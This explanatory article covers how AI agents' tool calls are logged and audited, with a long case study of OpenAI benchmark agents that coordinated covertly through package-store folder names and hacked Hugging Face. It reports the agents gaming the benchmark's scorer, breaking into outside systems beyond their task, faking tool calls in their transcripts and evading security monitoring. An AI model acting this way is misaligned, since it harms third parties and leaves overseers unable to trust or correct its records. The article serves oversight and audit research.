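# Auditing the tool calls of AI agents in large multi-agent logs

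## What agent logs record and what an audit asks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running a command, searching the web or editing a file. Each of these actions is a tool call, which the software normally records. Auditing an agent's tool calls means using those records afterwards to establish what the agent did and who was responsible.

A person can read the whole log of one agent that made twenty tool calls. This becomes harder when many agents run at once, share files and start one another. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack and over 70,000 messages and files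 on the message board the agents used to coordinate, too many for a person to read in full.

### How a tool call becomes a log entry

A language model produces only text, so it relies on other software to run its tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another request or finishes. Engineers call the program that runs this loop a harness.

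In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the local weather. The model first calls a tool named get_location, which the user's software runs, returning "San Francisco, CA". The model then calls get_weather with that city as input, receives the temperature and sky conditions, and writes its answer. The second call depends on the first, but no field in the second call refers to the first. With only two calls, a reader can easily infer the link because the same city appears in the first call's result and the second call's input.

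A transcript is the stored record of one agent run from start to end. It holds the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning if the operator keeps it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three fields for a call, which are an identifier, the tool's name and the input. The result is a separate entry that holds the returned content and repeats the identifier so that software can match it to the call. If the call fails, the result can also carry an error flag. In Anthropic's example, the weather service is down, and the result entry holds an error message instead of a forecast.

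Engineers who run large software services keep another kind of record, the span. A span describes one operation, with its start and end times, an identifier and a link to the operation that started it. The spans from one request or run form a tree called a trace. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of field names from the open-source telemetry project OpenTelemetry, includes a span for executing a tool. The table shows how such a span might look for a weather call. The tool, its input and its result follow OpenTelemetry's own sample, but the span numbers and times are invented.

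| Field | Sample value | When software should record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Span identifier | 7 | always |
| Parent span | 4 (the agent run) | whenever another operation started this one |
| Start and end | 14:02:07.31 to 14:02:07.94 | always |
| Operation name | execute_tool | required |
| Tool name | get_weather | recommended |
| Tool call identifier | call_VSPygqKTWdrhaFErNvMV18Yl | recommended if available |
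| Arguments | location: Paris | only if the operator opts in |
| Result | rainy, 57°F | only if the operator opts in |
| Error type | (empty) | required if the call ended in an error |

An auditor would most want the arguments and result of a tool call, but neither is recorded by default. OpenTelemetry is cautious about recording this content because it is often large and may be sensitive, and storing it costs money and can fall under privacy rules. For production systems where these are concerns, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. The conventions have the status "Development", and a notice on OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* directs readers to a new repository, so the field names may still change.

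Even a record with every field filled in follows a command only as far as the harness. The command then passes through several pieces of software, each of which parses it again, before it reaches the program that acts on it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 47,828 shell calls from the working sessions of six developers at one company, all on Windows. They used probes that recorded what each piece of software received without executing anything. The shell tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Ordinary short commands came through intact, so the share across all shell calls is lower. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases.

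This matters when assigning responsibility for failures. Judgments based on transcripts alone attributed 95.1% of the failures in those sessions to the model, but Yang and colleagues found that the path between harness and program had caused more than half. A transcript is good evidence of what the agent asked for and what came back, but weaker evidence of what ran.

### Subagents and the records they leave

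An agent can start other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance of the model with its own context window, which is the text it can work from. The subagent completes a task and returns only the result. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also has its own instructions, tool access and permissions.

Subagents run in isolation to keep clutter out of the main conversation, but this also keeps their work out of the main transcript. If a subagent runs forty commands and returns a paragraph, the parent's transcript contains only the call and the paragraph. The forty commands are in a second transcript, if anyone stored it. An investigator therefore needs the multi-agent log, meaning all the records of a set of agents that ran together or affected one another. A trace can in principle link these records,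 since the subagent's spans can be nested under the span that started it.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies and found that logging methods widely capture each agent's local activity, such as its model calls, tool calls, inputs and outputs. They less consistently capture interactions between agents and the reasoning and permissions behind actions. Wang and colleagues plausibly explain the gaps in reasoning and permissions by noting that software can observe an operation directly, but somebody has to deliberately expose a reason or permission and attach it to the action.

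When a user resumes an old Claude Code conversation, the new transcript contains copies of the earlier calls, so adding up the calls in every transcript counts some of them more than once. Yang and colleagues treated a conversation, its subagents and its resumed continuations as one session and counted each call once.

### Observability, monitoring and auditing

People use the same records for three different jobs, and a log that serves one of them well can be useless for another.

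Observability means being able to see what a system is doing from the events it emits. For example, an engineer might notice on a dashboard that get_weather takes four seconds and look for the cause. Monitoring continuously checks those events against set conditions and raises an alarm when one is met, such as a hundred failed calls in a minute or a command that touches a password file. Auditing starts after the events, often from a complaint, and has to establish what happened and who was responsible.

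OpenTelemetry marks certain fields as useful for sampling, which means keeping some spans and dropping the rest. A chart of response times is still about as useful if nine in ten spans are dropped, but an audit may depend on one of the dropped spans. Monitoring is limited in a different way, because someone must decide in advance what to test for, and auditors usually don't know their question until after the events.

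The position paper *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between what a log records and what an auditor needs to know. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. A dashboard will show that the email was sent. But suppose the agent had first tried to send a different email, a policy check had blocked it, the agent had changed the text, and a human had approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or got around it.

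Nian and colleagues argue that blocking bad actions as they happen is very important but doesn't remove the need for an audit, because auditors still need an explanation for each blocked action and a trace of each allowed one. This seems right, if only because the damage came from actions that were allowed.

### Five conditions for auditability

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditing and auditability. Accountability is the goal that someone can determine whether a system complied with its rules and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditing is the process of reaching that goal, and auditability is the property of the system that makes the process possible. They define auditability by what a defensible verdict must contain. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding of compliance or violation, r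 is the responsible party, and σ is the guarantee that protects the evidence. Each of the five elements gives one condition for auditability.

- Action recoverability: the record contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct each one.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record also contains the phases around those actions, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents.
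- Policy checkability: the record has the fields that someone needs to decide whether an action broke a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution: an auditor can follow the chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person or agent that set it going.
- Evidence integrity: an auditor can verify that nobody has altered the record.

The first condition has two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that survive for each action that left a trace, averaged across those actions. For example, an auditor may need the tool name, time, arguments and result for each of a thousand tool calls logged with OpenTelemetry's content fields switched off. Coverage is 1 because every call left a trace, but fidelity is 0.5 because the log lacks the arguments and results, which show what the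 calls did.

An auditor who has only the log cannot calculate the coverage rate, because its denominator includes actions that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with lifecycle coverage, which does not by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred but was not recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the entry and exit of each phase, but leave the problem open. Estimating completeness in a real audit therefore requires evidence from outside the log.

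Policy checkability allows three outcomes: compliance, violation, and undecidable. For example, if a rule requires the user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool, but the log format has no place to record approvals, then no number of logged events can settle whether an agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues prove this as a proposition and admit that it is not deep, but it is the most useful practical point in the paper because a designer fixes the log format long before anyone knows what the audit will be about.

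One proposed scale for log integrity has four levels. At the first, anyone can change an entry without detection. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a hash-chained log gives each entry a mathematical fingerprint that depends on the entries before it, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it.

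The Hugging Face case shows a gap in this scale. Some of the agents found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always to a limited extent. By the end of the period they examined, the agents had not found a way to edit past entries. The upper levels of the scale all guard against later editing, and signing a transcript that was false from the start only authenticates the false record. Record fidelity could cover this case if the command that actually ran counts as a necessary field, but an ordinary transcript would then fall short on that field for honest agents too, as the altered shell commands show.

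Nian and colleagues have not measured all five conditions in an audit of a single deployed system, and they do not claim to have. They do not say how high to set the thresholds, and their evidence for feasibility comes from their own tools. The conditions work best as a checklist of ways a record can fail. Wijk and colleagues reached findings from transcripts that were partly false, which suggests treating the conditions as matters of degree.

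### The questions, and a small example

An auditor reviewing tool calls asks which calls the agents made, in what order, on what data, on whose authority and with what effect.

The first question is the closest to a simple lookup, provided the log includes the arguments. The order of calls is clear from their position within one transcript but harder to establish across transcripts. The data a call used is also hard to identify, because an argument usually names a file but not the version the tool found there. The log may not show on whose authority a call was made. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A initiated the task. The log may not show a call's effect either, because the result field holds only what the tool returned, and a command can delete a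 folder and return nothing.

In an invented example that raises the questions of both order and data, a planner agent P starts two subagents, A and B, which may then run at the same time. Each of the three makes four calls, and each agent's transcript lists its own calls in order.

| Agent | First call | Second call | Third call | Fourth call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner P | p1: start A | p2: start B | p3: read report | p4: submit |
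| Agent A | a1: search | a2: read settings | a3: write data.csv | a4: run tests |
| Agent B | b1: list folder | b2: read data.csv | b3: write report | b4: run tests |

An older data.csv was in the folder before P began, and a3 replaced its contents. An auditor needs to determine whether B read the file before or after A rewrote it. Call b2 would have succeeded with either version, so the lack of an error does not show which one B read. If B read the old version, P submitted a report based on superseded data, and the fault may lie in how P scheduled the work. If B read the new version, the report is based on what A wrote, and a wrong figure in it could be A's mistake.

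## How much work a real reconstruction took

The planner example has twelve calls in three short transcripts. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. Wijk and colleagues described their methods in enough detail to show how much work it took to find out what the agents had done.

The attack began during a test. On July 8, 2026, agents at OpenAI were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Many had impossible tasks, because in an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's programs the given flaw does not give access to the flag. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages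 in Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software packages, by creating folders with the messages as names. About 1,200 agents had used this message board by July 13. The roughly 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

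### The records

The investigators worked from two collections, one of which was the set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Many of these transcripts were several million tokens long. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, roughly three quarters of an English word. OpenAI redacted some of the exact figures.

The other was a copy of the part of Artifactory that served as the main message board. It held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them had names beginning with "zz", a prefix the agents used because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these names appeared at the top. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of files, since agents had to cut a file up and spread it over hundreds or thousands of folder names to share it. After grouping the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files,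 about 63,000 other messages, and a remainder they could not classify with confidence. Together these make up the figure of over 70,000 messages and files, or one for every 17 "zz" entries and one for roughly every 290 entries in the copy.

Wijk and colleagues still had to check the other 18.8 million entries for more messages. These entries were not in their own dataset, so the team examined them with an OpenAI researcher, using a random sample picked by GPT-5.6 Sol. The entries did not look like deliberate communication. The team estimated that over 90% came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, for example by trying to reach web addresses through Artifactory, and that under 5% came from ordinary package installation. A study of what the agents told each other could leave these entries out, but an audit of every tool call would have to include them because they are traces of calls.

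### Three visits and a growing dataset

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. On each return visit, they had more data and were allowed to process it faster.

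| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Message board entries | Token limit per minute | State of the conclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | about 80, later about 285 | about 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million | too uncertain to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | about 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million | clear on the kinds of message, unsure how sophisticated the coordination was |
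| August 15–16 | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million | a chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery of faked tool calls |

The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit, so the investigators had little time to use it. In their first report to OpenAI, they wrote that they did not know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or how much was missing. On August 3 they sent a proposal for a much broader set of records. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take much more time and chose to proceed with the existing data, on the understanding that the report would describe the gaps.

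The 285 transcripts had large gaps. During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written messages about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

The way OpenAI had selected these transcripts probably explains some of this. OpenAI had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a sensible way to find the agents that broke in but a worse way to find out how the attack came about, because an agent that handed out assignments or built a tool two days earlier may never have mentioned any of those things. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for ExploitGym transcripts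 from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address followed by "zz". This gave 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the earlier set.

The larger dataset let the investigators correct at least one serious misreading. When they had only 285 transcripts, they took the word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages and the agents' reasoning, for a phase of one of the joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to a chief coordinator. This agent had taken over the notes of the message board's founder, which had a similar name, and had then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

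They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. Once they could trace almost any message to its writer, they were more confident that each name usually did. Without that, they could not have firmly established what any individual agent was responsible for.

The investigators also found the faked tool calls only on the third visit, while following up on the results of a search for deception from an earlier visit. That search had missed them. The final report therefore differs from the earlier drafts in substance as well as in confidence.

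The six days on site were only part of the work. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published their report on August 26. In those four weeks, they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and sent OpenAI six versions of it.

### Reading time and checking time

OpenAI gave the investigators free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. This averages about $308 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, though the credits also covered work on the message board and repeated analyses as the data grew. Three people spent a combined 18 days on site, so the credits used came to about $22,000 for each day one person worked there.

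The exact lengths of the transcripts are not public, so the following estimate of how long people would have needed to read them is only an illustration. It assumes 2 million tokens per transcript, 0.75 words per token, a reading speed of 238 words a minute and a working year of 2,000 hours.

- 1,300 transcripts × 2 million tokens = 2.6 billion tokens
- 2.6 billion tokens × 0.75 = 1.95 billion words
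- 1.95 billion words ÷ 238 words a minute = 8.2 million minutes, or about 137,000 hours
- 137,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = about 68 working years

At 400 million tokens a minute, the limit on the third visit, a language model can read the same text in 6.5 minutes. At the original limit of 40 million, it needs 65 minutes. If the average transcript held 5 million tokens instead of 2 million, a person would need about 171 years and the model about 16 minutes at the higher limit. The model's times are lower bounds because they exclude the text it writes and any failed requests, but no plausible correction would close the gap between the model and a person.

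So reading the log did not hold the investigation back. On the larger dataset, the investigators ran twelve classifier sweeps, in each of which a language model goes through every part of the log looking for one kind of behaviour. On the same assumptions, twelve sweeps take 78 minutes at the top rate. The investigators could therefore check the whole log again whenever they thought of a new question.

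They could not keep up with the answers from their analysis agents, the AI agents they used to read and summarise the logs. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. At an assumed 500 words a page, one person would need 35 hours, most of a working week, just to read a thousand pages. Checking takes longer because the reader has to compare each claim with the transcripts.

The investigators write that they had no time during the last visit to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. Those sweeps looked for large joint projects, for team structures and coordination, and for sophisticated evasion of security monitoring. They bore on two of the seven questions the investigators had agreed to answer, which were whether the agents had collaborated significantly and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The investigators answered both using other analyses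 and, on evasion, examples from a smaller sweep during the second visit. They read the results of a fourth sweep, on other targets the agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face, only quickly. Lack of time also meant that they ran or inspected far fewer of the message board files than the 4,489 they decoded.

The text itself also slows checking down. The first message on the main board was this:

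`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The agent was working on a program whose name begins with "PhaseOne" and had to exploit flaw ARV010841. It had worked out that the program discards the flawed code's output, so the flaw cannot expose the flag, and it was asking other agents for ideas. The message takes a few seconds to read, but to confirm this meaning, someone has to find the right transcript and follow the several hours of work that led up to the message. The 68-year estimate above assumes the reading speed for ordinary prose, so it is, if anything, too low.

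Wijk and colleagues read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually selected those parts. They acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to these agents, which were often unreliable. They also write that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI. Both statements are convincing. With this much material, an investigator has to use a machine to select what people read, and a faster machine only produces more output that people should check.

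### Other reconstructions of the same attack

OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated the attack too, using different records. Hugging Face started first, without knowing who the attacker was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. On July 27, the company followed up with a technical timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from early July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on a code sandbox, a rented computing environment used in the attack.

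Reviewing Hugging Face's list of actions was a far smaller job than reviewing the transcripts. At 30 seconds per action, a person would need about 147 hours, or 18 working days, to review all 17,600. The job was smaller mostly because the transcripts also held the agents' reasoning, the result of every call, and days of work unrelated to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report covers the longest period, from the first stray file that an agent left in Artifactory on May 8 to the clean-up in late July. OpenAI had to trace the agents through its own network, Hugging Face's servers and the accounts of other organisations. It used security alerts, stored data from Artifactory and files from an outside account where the agents had kept stolen credentials and attack tools. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the key findings.

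| Investigators | Period covered | Main records | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wijk and colleagues | June 26 to July 13, almost entirely from July 7 | transcripts with reasoning, copy of the message board | no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| OpenAI | May 8 to late July | alerts, stored Artifactory data, files from an outside account | investigated its own conduct |
| Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | logs of the attackers' actions | had to infer the agents' motives |

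Neither company could have traced the attack from end to end using only its own logs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. On July 20, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the outside account and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. A few identifiers matched across the two companies' records, which established who was responsible a week after the attack had ended.

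The accounts also support each other on timing, and the busiest day is the same in both. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article on an Italian technology site, 3,779 of the actions date from July 9 and 7,677 from July 11. Wijk and colleagues found that agents took over an outside sandbox on the morning of July 9 and later used it as a base for the attack. They also found that the agents only obtained working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and first got data out of its servers on July 11, with a malicious dataset. If the sandbox is the one whose logs Hugging Face recovered, the many actions on July 9 were preparation for the attack.

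The two accounts agree less well on details. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them to the message board. OpenAI describes what seems to be the same event but counts 14 credentials. The two counts may use different criteria, but neither account explains the difference, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published. Both teams had access to the same company's records, yet they reported different numbers for a simple fact about one tool call and its result.

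The accounts also differ on motive. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face infers that the attacker wanted to steal the test solutions, and it describes the attacker as a single agent. OpenAI also writes that agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their explanation fits better, because the agents had already discovered how to calculate their flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag, so they thought they needed a way to get a calculated one past it. The downloads from Hugging Face look the same under either explanation, so a log of actions could not have shown which was correct.

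### The terms of access

OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. It agreed to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. Wijk and colleagues were not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems, and they could not query the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

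The investigation also covered a narrow range of dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The official period began on June 26, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 7, so Fortune's dates are nearly right in practice. Much of what happened fell outside July 7 to 13, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it. According to that account, agents were already leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May. On June 27, staff investigating an alert traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 19, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

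Some of the earlier evidence may still exist. OpenAI told the investigators that switching to a fresh copy of Artifactory on July 6 had erased the messages on the previous board. But OpenAI also wrote in its report that it had preserved the old system's storage when it took that system offline the day before. If that storage includes the old messages, a later investigation could read them.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues had quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private version, but OpenAI allowed only thirty, so they had to paraphrase any others they wanted to keep. They also could not say for certain which agent had requested the search for Hugging Face credentials, because they wrote that passage away from OpenAI's premises and could no longer look it up.

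An inquiry on these terms is arguably not independent in the usual sense. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the questions and the dates, supplied the evidence and the computing power, and could remove text from the report. It could also decline to invite anyone next time. The investigators write that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their claims. They took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They call the exercise an excellent precedent and praise OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming.

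OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them about a thousand more transcripts, which revealed that its agents had faked tool calls. A company that only wanted a harmless report would probably not have done this. But OpenAI was free to refuse, and on August 3 it had chosen not to assemble the broader data. If it had kept to that decision, the published account would have relied on transcripts containing less than a third of the relevant activity.

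## How tool calls are recorded and what the records miss

The first transcripts that OpenAI selected left out most of the agents behind the attack, but OpenAI still had the missing transcripts and could hand them over later, which is impossible for a call that no software recorded. A log's contents depend largely on where the recording software runs. Wang and colleagues call it integrated instrumentation when the recorder runs inside the agent's own software, and boundary interception when it runs outside, at a point that the agent's requests have to pass. They compared published logging methods on both, and on eight other criteria covering which events a method captures and what it keeps about them.

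### Recording inside the agent's software

In the planner example, agent A's call a3 writes the file data.csv. The simplest way to record this call is with a wrapper, a short function that stands in for the tool's own function. When A's harness calls the write tool, the wrapper records the time, the tool's name and the arguments, then passes the call to the real function. When the result comes back, the wrapper records it and returns it to the harness unchanged. AgentTrace, one of the approaches in the comparison, finds an agent's public methods in a Python program and wraps them to record each method's inputs and outputs.

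A callback does the same job without replacing the function. The developer supplies code that the agent framework runs whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start or end of a tool call. This takes less work than wrapping every tool, but it only covers the events the framework's developers chose to offer. ReDel, a toolkit for agents that start further agents, has built-in events and lets developers define their own. It also records the messages between agents and which agent started which.

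OpenTelemetry spans give these recordings a common format. The wrapper opens a span before the tool runs, fills in its fields, and closes it when the tool returns.

Linking the spans of several agents takes an extra step called context propagation. When P starts A, P's software creates a span for call p1 inside a trace with an identifier such as T1. A's software needs both the trace identifier and p1's span identifier. If A runs in the same program, the tracing library can pass them in memory. If A runs on another machine, P's software usually puts them in a header, a line of metadata sent with the request to start A. A's software reads the header, uses T1 for its own spans, and records p1 as the parent of A's run. An auditor who finds the span for a3 can then follow its parents back to P.

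This works only if every program along the way forwards the header. If a message queue between P and A drops it, A's software starts a new trace, and the log shows P's and A's work as unrelated. The auditor sees no error, because each trace is valid on its own. Even an unbroken trace records only which operation started which. It shows that A and B have the same parent, but not whether B read the version of data.csv that A wrote.

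Instrumentation also records only what happens inside the software it runs in. If A runs a shell command that starts a second program, and that program deletes a folder, the wrapper records only the command and any text it returned.

### Recording at a boundary

A gateway is a server that all requests from agents to tools must pass through, so it can copy each request and response. A proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for connecting agents to tools, does this for any tool that uses the format. The agent's software connects to the proxy as if it were the tool, and the proxy records each message before forwarding it. Since the format is standard, the proxy can read the tool's name and arguments whatever framework the agent uses. One gateway in Wang and colleagues' comparison also keeps identifiers for each delegation, so an auditor can connect requests that different agents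 made to different services.

Neither a gateway nor a proxy records a command that runs on the agent's own machine. AgentSight records these commands with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's kernel when a chosen event occurs. Some of its probes sit at the interface to the encryption software, where the agent's traffic with the model is still readable. Others sit at the kernel interfaces that programs must use to start a process or open a file. AgentSight can therefore record both the model's request for a command and the command's effects on the system, without changes to the agent. The interfaces it uses are stable, which helps when agent frameworks change often.

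The two kinds of record are hard to join because the kernel identifies processes by number and does not track agents or tasks. If ten agents share a machine, someone has to work out which agent's request led to a particular deletion. Wang and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of boundary methods, which cover more of the system but need extra information to attribute what they record.

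Interception also slows each call. Nian and colleagues report measurements for Aegis, a gate that some of them helped build. Aegis mainly blocks dangerous calls, but it also writes a signed record of each call's tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A user would not notice this, because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. But the calls came one after another, so the test shows little about a gateway that serves a thousand agents at once. Aegis also records the immediate caller more reliably than the chain of agents behind it, so its signed records only partly establish who was responsible.

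The table compares what the methods can capture. The entries follow from how each method works and not from a side-by-side test.

| What an auditor needs | Instrumentation | Gateway or protocol proxy | Probes like AgentSight's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which agent made the call | yes | only if the request names the agent | only after matching processes to agents |
| The agent's reasoning | if the framework exposes it | no | if it appears in the model traffic |
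| Arguments and result | yes, if the operator switches this on | yes, for calls that pass through | yes, from the model traffic |
| Programs that a command starts | no | no | yes |
| Scripts that outlive the agent run | no | only requests they send through it | yes, on the same machine |

Instrumentation and intercepting calls at a boundary complement each other, so it would make sense to use both. Most of the methods in the comparison rely on instrumentation, a smaller group intercept calls, and only a few do both. The Agent Execution Record of Vispute and colleagues does both, storing an agent's intent, evidence and changes of plan together with operations that an outside observer could see. Companies may be doing better than the published research suggests, because Wang and colleagues excluded industrial documentation and papers that introduce a tool without enough technical detail.

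### What gets lost between agents

To link the two ends of an exchange, an auditor needs a message identifier that appears in both records. Suppose agent A logs sending a message at 14:02 and agent B logs receiving one at 14:03. Without a shared identifier, the auditor can only guess that the two entries describe the same message. That guess is safe with two agents, but not with hundreds posting to the same place. Some of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared keep these links by recording delegations or tracing messages across systems.

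The Hugging Face case was harder, and context propagation would not have solved it. OpenAI's test software launched the agents, so a trace would have shown them all as siblings under the same test. But assignments sent through folder names in Artifactory directed much of their work. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received assignments that came from the chief coordinator, directly or through other agents. A trace would have shown the wrong parent for that work, or at least an incomplete one.

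The investigators had to rebuild the links from the transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the five most important messages written and the ten most important read in each context window, and then matched writes with reads. This gave about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, which they believe is more than the agents sent. They estimate that they counted 2 to 10% of messages twice because matches failed, and they suspect a larger part of the excess came from messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for example because they were too long. The result was good enough to show what the agents were working on, but an auditor should not treat any single reconstructed link as a recorded fact.

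Authorship was also uncertain, since any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent announced that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. In response, some agents began signing their messages. Each posted a public key under its name and attached signatures that others could check against the key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, under 1% of those on the board. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first posted the key, but not which agent run that was. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

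An operator could do this more reliably by giving each agent run its own key at launch and having the harness sign the messages. Signed delegation tokens, which Nian and colleagues discuss, address a related problem. They record who authorised an agent to act, but not the retries, handoffs and tool calls that follow.

Reasons and permissions are difficult to add to a log afterwards. If a log lacks an agent's reasoning, an analyst can try to infer it, as the Watson system does by reconstructing plausible reasoning from the agent's visible inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues, who review Watson, point out that this moves the record further from what anyone observed. In an audit, reconstructed reasoning is a hypothesis, because several motives can produce the same calls, as the competing explanations for the Hugging Face downloads showed.

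### Gaps within a transcript

When a long run fills the model's context window, the harness may drop older entries or replace them with a summary. If the operator stores only the final context, the earlier calls are lost. A summary may include the fact that the tests passed but omit the command that ran them. Operators can avoid this by storing each entry as it occurs, separately from the model's context.

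Other transcripts end too early. Wijk and colleagues traced three messages to agents whose transcripts had ended about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours before the messages appeared. They do not know how many transcripts have this problem. The missing endings matter because agents submit their work at the end of a run. Many of the most important agents stopped suddenly at around 01:30 on July 12, and some of their transcripts lack the final part. The investigators think this is one reason their searches found less than expected about how agents submitted their tasks.

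Container resets removed material from the middle of runs. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. During the attack, some containers returned to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory and transcript from that point on. Messages the agent had posted during the erased period stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending, and reasoned about this explicitly.

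The investigators estimated the loss from resets whose length they could judge and assumed that the others were similar. This suggested that agents lost 7.5% of their running time after discovering the message board. The investigators thought this figure overstated the lost activity and settled on 3 to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outside readers cannot check the correction, which roughly halved the estimate.

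Even a complete transcript can omit some of what an agent caused. The message that appeared three and a half hours after a transcript's last entry came from a background script, which posted to the board whenever a file-archiving program ran. The investigators found the tool call that had started the script many hours earlier. They suspect that the agent was still running and that the end of its transcript is missing, but they could not rule out that the script had kept running after the agent stopped.

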